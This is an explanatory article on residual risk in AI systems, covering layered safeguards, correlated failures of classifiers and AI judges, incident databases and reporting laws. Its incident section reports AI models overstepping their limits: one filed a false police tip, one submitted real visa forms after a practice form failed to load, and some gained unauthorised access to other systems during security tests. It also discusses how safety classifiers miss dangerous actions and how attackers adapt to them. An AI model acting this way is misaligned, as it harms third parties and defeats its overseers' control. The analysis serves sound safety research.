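# Residual Risk and Continuing Risk Management for AI Systems with Few Recorded Failures

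## What residual risk is and how risk management is organised

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards have had their actual effect, which may be smaller than their designers hoped. For example, a driver can still die in a car with good brakes, seat belts and airbags. Risk management is the organised work of finding out what could go wrong with a product or an activity and reducing the danger to a level people will accept. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most mature safety-critical industries distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, and use both to check a system against limits chosen beforehand. Airlines can estimate residual risk from long accident records, but companies that run AI systems mostly cannot, because the systems are new and keep changing.

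### The basic terms

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. The agent handles one million customer tasks a month. It can make payments, some of them irreversible, so it could send money without authorisation.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft product standards. Engineers usually call it Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the example, the hazard is the agent with its authority to pay, even in a month when every payment is correct. The harm is the money a customer loses.

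Severity is how bad the harm is, which depends on its size and on whether anyone can undo it. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, refers in its risk lexicon to European guidelines with four severity categories, which depend partly on whether an injured person can recover. By the same reasoning, a wrong payment is less severe if the bank can get the money back.

Likelihood is the chance of something happening. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which adopts ISO's risk vocabulary unchanged, allows likelihood to be a measured frequency or someone's judgement, expressed in numbers or words. "Unlikely" in a risk document may therefore be based on ten years of data or on the opinions of people in one meeting.

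Exposure is the amount of use, in tasks, hours or miles, in which a failure could have occurred. The ISO/IEC guide treats exposure as part of likelihood. Harm happens only if somebody is exposed to the hazard, a hazardous event occurs, and nobody avoids or limits the damage. In the agent's case, a task gives it an opportunity to make a payment, it sends money it should not have sent, and nobody stops the transfer before it clears. The company can work on each of these steps separately.

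A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. ISO calls it a "control", and Guide 51 calls it a "risk reduction measure", a category that ranges from redesigning the product so that the hazard disappears to training and supervising its users. A spending cap on the agent and a human check on large transfers would both be safeguards. Safeguards do not always work as intended, as ISO notes in its definition of a control.

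Inherent risk is the risk the system would pose with no safeguards. Suppose the agent would then send 100 unauthorised payments a month, and the cap and the human check together stop 99. The inherent risk is 100 such payments a month, and the residual risk, which customers still face, is one. Inherent risk is hard to measure because a log of blocked transfers captures only part of it, and nobody can log the bad payments that the model's training kept it from attempting. The ISO vocabulary defines residual risk but not inherent risk.

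According to the ISO/IEC guide, every product carries some residual risk. The guide therefore discourages "safe" and "safety" as labels. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word "safety" as an assurance that there is no risk.

### Two definitions of risk

The standards define risk differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guidelines known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be bad, good or both. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which excludes good effects.

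The difference matters because the objectives at stake may be the company's rather than its customers'. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the company behind the payment agent faces both a risk that customers will lose money and a risk that sign-ups will beat the forecast, and it may weigh one against the other. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists, among the ways to treat a risk, sharing it through contracts or insurance, keeping it by informed decision, and even increasing it to pursue an opportunity. The company could therefore reduce its own risk by writing terms of service that leave customers to bear the cost of a wrong payment, even though just as many customers would lose money as before.

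Under the Guide 51 definition, that manoeuvre achieves nothing, which is a good reason to prefer that definition for safety work, as Ziosi and colleagues do. They take the order of steps from ISO 31000 and their content from Guide 51, and count only measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, leaving out risk transfer and acceptance.

Using Guide 51's definition of risk has drawbacks. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to property or the environment, and discrimination by an AI system does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Ziosi and colleagues add that such harms are hard to express as estimates of any kind. ISO's approach also draws attention to missing information, which its vocabulary calls uncertainty and treats as the root source of risk. Anyone estimating the failure rate of a system with almost no recorded failures needs to keep this in mind, but can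 do so without adopting the rest of ISO's definition.

Guide 51 also does not specify how to combine probability with severity. The common method is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss. By this measure, one loss of $1 million a year is equal to a thousand losses of $1,000 a year, although the single large loss could ruin somebody and each small one would only be an annoyance. Many risk assessments therefore report probability and severity separately.

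### The cycle

Risk management follows much the same order whatever definition is used. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO 31000 has the same sequence under slightly different names.

In planning, the company defines the system's purpose and boundaries, who will use it and who else it could hurt, considering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It also sets the acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which it will not release the system or keep it running. For the payment agent, it is hard to decide whether the bank's fraud checks are inside the boundary and whether the system is still the same one after the model's supplier ships an update.

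Identification produces a list of hazards, the events that could turn them into harm, the consequences, and the existing safeguards. Engineers have structured methods for this. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For a refund, "no" could mean that it never arrives, and "more" that it is ten times the right amount. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts from the components and works out how each can fail and what would follow. The results go into a risk register, which should also record the assumptions and methods behind the list, so that later readers can see which areas nobody examined.

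In analysis, the team estimates the likelihood and severity of each item. For the agent, they estimate how many unauthorised payments to expect per million tasks and how large those payments would be. In evaluation, they compare the estimate with the acceptance criterion. If the risk is acceptable, the system can go into use. Otherwise, the team moves to mitigation and adds or strengthens safeguards.

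The team then repeats the assessment to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the new safeguards running, and compares it with the criterion. If it is still too high, the team repeats the cycle. Guide 51 describes the same process. The team can't get the new estimate by subtracting the safeguard's expected benefit from the first one, because, as the ISO vocabulary notes, treating a risk can create new ones. For example, a human check on large transfers may delay a payment that a customer urgently needs, or reviewers may fall into the habit of clicking "approve". The team therefore has to look for new risks as well as recalculate the original one.

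In practice the first pass rarely measures inherent risk either. By the time the company tests its agent, the supplier has already trained the model to refuse some requests, and the bank has its own fraud checks. The risk that one team calls inherent is therefore often the risk left after another team's safeguards, and the estimate means little without a list of the safeguards that were running.

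Risk management also continues after a system is released. According to the principles in ISO's guidelines, risks appear, change and disappear as their surroundings change, and the 2018 revision emphasised repetition more than the previous edition did. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* has reached the committee draft stage.

### How aviation turns accidents into a rate

In an industry with a long record, much of the analysis comes down to a division. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025:

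rate = failures ÷ exposure = 51 ÷ 38.7 million ≈ 1.32 accidents per million flights

That is one accident for roughly every 760,000 flights. The figure measures residual risk directly because it reflects how well pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and every other safeguard actually worked, so nobody has to estimate how much each one contributed. The count also includes accidents from causes that no one had foreseen, as long as somebody died or the aircraft was damaged badly enough.

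Even so, the rate is not precise to two decimal places. If accidents happen independently, chance typically shifts a yearly count by about its square root, which for 51 is about 7. The same underlying danger could easily have produced a rate between 1.1 and 1.5. That range includes the 2024 rate of 1.42, so the fall since then could be due to chance.

The accident rate also depends on which flights and what damage are counted. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, gives 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in the same year, or 2.2 per million. IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight, while ICAO's fell from ten to four. ICAO covers scheduled commercial flights, whereas IATA also includes repositioning flights and some charters, and it counts damage only above a cost threshold.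 IATA has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage has gradually come to count as an accident.

For all that, the method works, because aviation comes close to meeting three conditions.

An accident rate fluctuates widely when there are too few events. IATA gives turboprop operators in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, a rate of zero for 2024 and 64.86 per million for 2025, about sixteen times the world figure for turboprops. The increase came from four accidents. The worst outcomes are rare even worldwide. Two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025, and by ICAO's count deaths rose from 296 to 387 in a year when accidents fell.

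The exposure has to be known. Flights are easy to count, and IATA takes its totals mainly from a commercial provider of flight data.

The system also has to stay much the same, or last year's rate no longer describes it. Aviation changes slowly enough that pooling five years of data still makes sense. IATA's five-year average for fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

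General-purpose AI most clearly fails the stability condition, because a new model, a rewritten instruction or an extra tool can change the failure rate from one day to the next. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of the safeguards are also new, and some have no sustained record in real use. There are also too few events where the harm is severe, and the incident databases that might supply them depend largely on voluntary reports. The company behind the payment agent knows its exposure exactly, since it can count the tasks the agent handles, but outsiders have little information about how much people use AI systems or for what.

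Instability is the most serious problem because it prevents a company from simply waiting until it has seen enough events to estimate their rate. Suppose the agent makes one unauthorised payment per million tasks. At a million tasks a month, the company would see about twelve in a year, give or take three or four, and could estimate the rate tolerably well. If the rate is one in 100 million, the company should expect only one event in a little over eight years, and no company will run the same model, with the same tools and customers, for that long.

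### Known risks and risks nobody has thought of

The unauthorised payment is a known risk with an uncertain rate. The company can search the logs for such payments and design tests that try to provoke them. Its estimate of the rate may be badly wrong, but it knows which event to count, and more evidence will narrow the range of plausible rates.

Residual risk in the full sense has to include risks that nobody has identified, because they harm customers too. These risks are not in the risk register, and nobody tests for them. Another million tasks without a recorded failure would do little to reduce the uncertainty about them, since people reading the logs would not recognise such a failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that residual risk can include unidentified risk. The ISO/IEC guide is narrower. Its procedure works through a list of identified hazards, and it describes "safe"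 as protected from recognised hazards.

Counting harms by outcome, whatever the cause, helps with part of the problem. Aviation accident statistics include every wrecked aircraft, and the company could likewise count every payment that a customer successfully disputes. This would capture unforeseen causes of a harm the company already has in mind, but it would miss other kinds of harm, such as an agent revealing one customer's address to another while explaining a refund it handled correctly. If the company's register covers only payments, an estimate of one unauthorised payment a month may be accurate and still be only a lower bound on the service's residual risk.

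## Why safeguards leave some risk

Suppose the payment agent would attempt 1,000 harmful payments a month without safeguards. This figure is higher than the earlier one to make small fractions easier to follow. The company adds two automatic checks, and in tests each misses 1% of harmful payments. That miss rate depends on which payments the testers tried, who was trying to get them through, and whether anything has changed since the tests.

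### Where the remaining risk comes from

The most obvious cause is that a check can't perfectly tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so making it stricter stops more of both. The AI company Anthropic met this trade-off in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The agent's "auto mode" uses an AI classifier to decide which actions may go ahead without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's figures, which the blog gu-log (2026) reproduces, the classifier's first stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 6.6% in a set of real actions that went too far. Adding a second stage cut wrongful stops to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The payment company would face the same choice. If it checked each of its million monthly tasks and wrongly stopped 8.5%, it would hold up about 85,000 legitimate tasks to stop at most 1,000 harmful payments. At 0.4%,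 it would still hold up about 4,000 legitimate tasks.

A company can't test every input. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10^60 different twenty-word messages, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, the sensible ones far outnumber any set of tests. Testers therefore use a sample, and the miss rate they measure holds only for similar cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 fixed rules that search an agent's proposed actions for dangerous patterns. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections that the developers had used to tune or patch the rules. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target.

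The miss rate can also rise because people respond to the safeguard. Fraudsters whose payments fail will try something else, and they only need to find cases the check misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that one classifier cut a simulated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different simulated attacker, with a thirtieth of the search effort, still succeeded 19% of the time. A miss rate from adversarial testing therefore depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard.

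Honest people also adapt to safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably safe, but Anthropic suspects that users approve some out of habit. In an Anthropic test described by the developer site Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Some users turn the requests off altogether, as Anthropic discusses in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

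The way a system is used also changes after release. The company might open the agent to business customers or connect it to a new bank, and its earlier tests would not have covered those payments. The company may not know that something has changed. In Yang's experiment, requests for one AI model went to an older version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a log entry naming the model.

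Some harm builds up over a longer period than any check covers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. Developers test many safeguards only on short exchanges, so they would miss a pattern like that.

A hazard that nobody has identified may have no safeguard at all. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI companies tend to analyse a similar set of risks, so several of them could overlook the same one. Unlike a detector, a limit on what the agent can do helps even with unidentified hazards. For example, a spending cap restricts the loss from a wrong payment even if the company never considered what caused it.

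Safeguards can also move risk or create it, as when a check holds up an urgent payment. Adding checks makes this worse, because any one of them can stop a legitimate request. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from separate tests of seven safeguards that the whole set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the assembled system refused 83%. Customers who meet too many refusals may turn to a channel that the company doesn't monitor. Even a good safeguard can increase exposure. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work unattended for longer, so the number of harmful actions could rise even if a smaller share of actions is harmful.

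### The arithmetic of layers

Since every check misses something, companies use several, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. If the two payment checks fail independently, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and their miss rates multiply:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful payments a month

That is about one every ten months. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause in common. Both checks might read the same customer record, for instance, and approve a payment when the record is wrong. Each check misses 10 of the 1,000 payments. One of the ten is due to the faulty record and gets past both checks. The other nine have separate causes, so those miss rates multiply as before:

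shared cause: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

separate causes: 1,000 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.08

total ≈ 1.08, or about 1.1 harmful payments a month

The company should now expect about 13 harmful payments a year instead of roughly one, as first calculated. This is a common-cause failure, and reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause, here 0.1, the beta factor.

Ten payments a month get past the first check, and the second check misses 1.08 of them, or nearly 11%. Its supplier can still truthfully advertise a miss rate of 1%, because that is the rate over all 1,000 payments, most of which the first check already catches.

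Improving the checks lowers the total only slightly unless it removes the common cause. If the company halved each check's separate misses, the total would fall only from 1.08 to about 1.02. Adding a third check that relied on the same customer record would still leave the total at about one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a general formula for two safeguards that examine the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

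Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are independent and, if the miss rates are equal, 1 when they always coincide. With miss rates of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 0.00109, again about 1.1 payments in 1,000. Even with this correlation, the second safeguard catches most of what the first one misses.

The formula can give wrong estimates when one safeguard changes an input before the next one checks it, so the company also has to test the assembled system. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, estimates from separate tests were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

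### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed that separate teams write the same program and that the versions then vote on each answer, assuming that different teams would make different mistakes. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

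Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and a program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further random cases and compared their output with a trusted reference program's.

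Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher could not explain the shared failures.

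About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. The specification had already been debugged in earlier use, so Knight and Leveson did not blame it. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing each safeguard separately could increase the proportion of remaining faults that are shared.

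The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, but they did not call it useless. Advocates of the method criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability such software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

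In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

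Voting still cut failures to about a third. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million cases and a group of three failed 131 times, though about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

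### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Companies often use one language model to check another, but the checker can miss errors that both models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching one another's.

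Exam questions are only a rough guide to safeguards. Yang's experiment is closer to the payment agent because it tested checks on AI agents' actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these 560 actions. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. When Yang combined one of those judges with the fixed rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

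So each AI judge missed about half of what the other missed. If the same were true of two payment checks that each missed 1% of harmful payments, about five harmful payments a month would get through, and the assumption that a tenth of misses are shared would look optimistic. Using judges from different companies made little difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge.

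Combining a judge with fixed rules looks like the better choice, but the evidence is limited. Yang found no correlation between them, but this does not show that they are independent, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. Mixing rules with judges had a much smaller advantage on another team's collection, where every check missed most cases. Adding rules also helps only if they catch cases the judges miss. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own misses by a fifth but added nothing to a group of three judges, because each case the new rules caught was already caught by at least one judge.

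Some of the shared misses may be hard cases. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how he measures difficulty and counts misses. The cause hardly matters to the company's customers, but it matters to whoever has to fix the problem. A new judge may help with a blind spot that only the old ones have, but it is unlikely to help with a payment that no judge could recognise as fraudulent from the information available.

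Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as people intend. To show why it matters, they consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

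Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that only pretends to be aligned. Three techniques that are easy to add to current models, including training on human feedback and training on AI feedback, shared almost all of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to a model generalizing dangerously from its training to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measured failure rates. It is more useful for choosing which techniques to combine than for estimating how much risk a combination leaves.

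### What the impossibility results prove

Several theorems show that some kinds of safeguard cannot be perfect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action, and anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the violation. But no finite set of rules whose approvals a machine can check will approve every safe program without approving any unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehave only if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

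The proof assumes that programs may run forever with unlimited memory. If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can always reach a decision, although for some programs this takes almost as long as the limit. The gatekeeper can also refuse when in doubt. Pérez-Acle shows that it can still have a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The payment company could do something similar by allowing payments only to accounts that the customer has already approved, although this would block some harmless payments. The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also permits such approaches, since it rules out only a general procedure that is infallible, complete and practical to run all at once.

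Other theorems concern filters on a language model's inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect its internal workings, and that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum time to solve. They also prove a version for output filters. They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, but they constructed the models for the proof and accept that these models behave in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't establish how well a filter would work on a company's actual model.

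*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) describes a limit to training as a safeguard. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part that are statistically distinguishable, and proves that some input will bring out the bad part's behaviour, however small that part is. Under this assumption, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it leaves a way to trigger it. The theorem requires longer inputs for rarer behaviours, so limiting input length could help. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of whether real models divide up in this way to later work.

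None of this measures the remaining risk. Pérez-Acle states that the theorems don't imply any particular probability of harm, and simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggested that the obstacle arises more from deliberately constructed programs than from typical ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues from such limits that alignment is not solvable in general, but allows that narrow problems may be. The theorems give the payment company good reason to distrust any claim of zero risk, but it can't use them to estimate whether to expect 0.1 harmful payments a month or five, because an agent with either rate is imperfect.

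### Which safeguards to prefer

The ISO/IEC guide ranks safeguards because some fail more easily than others. Designers should first make the product itself safer, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a feature of the product's design is likely to keep working, whereas a guard can break or people can get round it, and users may not follow the instructions.

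For the payment agent, a safer design might delay every payment for a day so that the customer can cancel it, or prevent the agent from paying strangers. The automatic checks and human review are protective measures. A notice that the agent can make mistakes is information for users, and it comes last because it leaves the customer to prevent the harm. Safer design has its own drawbacks, since a customer with a bill due today can't wait a day. If the agent only drafts payments for a person to send, the company has in effect replaced a design measure with human review, and Anthropic's approval figures suggest that this may achieve little.

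The ranking is harder to apply inside a language model. Ziosi and colleagues put changes to the training data first, then changes to the model, then measures in the surrounding system. The evidence they cite suggests that filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which looks like safer design, can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Methods for removing an ability after training often only suppress it, and users can bring it back. The guide puts design first because it lasts, so a measure shouldn't rank higher merely because it comes early in development. By that standard, a hard limit on what the agent may pay should rank above training it to be careful.

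Evidence on how well AI safeguards work in use is limited at every level of the ranking. Claude Code's auto mode is one of the better documented cases, but its published miss rates differ widely. Anthropic's figure of 17% came from 52 real actions, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the later test that Hyrax describes, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, a much smaller share than the human testers missed.

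*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent 2026 study of deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it did not monitor file edits. An AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors.

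The three results can all be correct, because the cases were different and Anthropic may have changed the classifier between tests. But none of them measures how much harm reached ordinary users with the safeguard switched on. If a company used them to predict how a similar check would handle 1,000 harmful payments a month, it would expect between 110 and 810 to get through, depending on which result it used. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the feature reduces risk without eliminating it, and recommends running it in an isolated environment.

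## What AI incident and near-miss records show and miss

Tests measure how well a safeguard handles cases that testers chose. Records of real events could show how much harm safeguards fail to prevent in ordinary use, as accident records do for airlines. But an AI failure enters the record only if someone detects it, reports it and classifies it correctly. It then makes the next system safer only if designers act on it. Events and details go missing at each step.

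### From an event to a safer design

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

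Nobody at Anthropic noticed Claude's false tip until late September. The police had received it, but their website marked it as spam, so no investigator saw it. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. By then, the event had been in both organisations' files for 81 days.

The same disclosure covered 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that this happened once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed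 none of the applications. If someone had caught the May submission, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

The incidents a company finds depend on how it searches. After a more serious set of events, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing files for an outside reviewer. Sometimes the company learns of a problem from an outsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flaw that let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work for several weeks,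 until a tip-off in April 2026.

Incident reports also leave out information, sometimes for good reason, which gives other developers less to learn from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved and some of the details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

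How a case is classified determines which other events it is counted with. The police tip could be classified as a false statement to the police, a badly written instruction, or a model exceeding its task, and each label suggests a different fix. Anthropic attributed most of the actions it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the visa forms well, but it fits the police tip less well because nothing had stopped the model from completing its task.

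Suppose the payment agent sends 12 unauthorised payments in a year. Customers notice nine and complain about six. Support staff attribute three of those complaints to customer error, and a newspaper reports one of the other three. A database built from news stories would contain only one of the 12 payments. If two newspapers each reported a different case the next year, the annual count would double even though the agent had not changed.

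### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, is the best-known public collection. Volunteers and editors gather published reports about harm from AI systems and group those about the same event. By 2025 it held more than 1,000 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories, so the monitor has several times as many entries but less human checking. It also includes events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD calls these "hazards", although in safety engineering a hazard is a source of harm rather than an event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity. This makes the collection easier to analyse but adds no events.

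All three therefore depend largely on what journalists cover. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) makes the same point about incident databases in general. News coverage favours harm that is visible, novel or connected to a famous company. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will be recorded, but an agent that underpays a thousand refunds by $3 each probably won't, because few customers would notice and the story wouldn't interest editors. Events inside a company before a product is released are recorded only if the company or somebody affected discloses them.

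Comparing the databases would not reveal how much they miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 150 and 100 are on both, the same method gives a total of 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. But the method assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. Two lists drawn from the same newspapers overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate is too low, and events that journalists never hear about don't affect it. Treating the lists as independent is the same mistake as multiplying the miss rates of two checks that share a cause of failure.

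The databases also lack exposure figures. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may have used them more, or reporters may have paid more attention. Without knowing how many tasks the systems carried out each year, nobody can convert the counts into rates and compare the two years.

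Even a company with complete logs has to choose the right exposure figure. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Three incidents in the original 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many tasks where this failure was unlikely. An automated first pass flagged signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, and counting only those would give a rate of one in 2.3 million. None of these rates is the risk to ordinary customers, because the incidents happened in security tests where the models ran without their usual safeguards and somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake.

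The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-described case is enough reason to add a hazard to a risk register. But the databases can't show whether one kind of failure is more common than another, or whether failures are becoming rarer.

### What companies must report by law

Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of these gaps, since they cover events that no journalist has heard about. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require such reports from developers of the most capable models.

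| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
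| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

California's thresholds are high. For example, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The deception clause comes closest to covering near misses because it requires no injury. But it applies only if the model deceived its developer to get around safeguards, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

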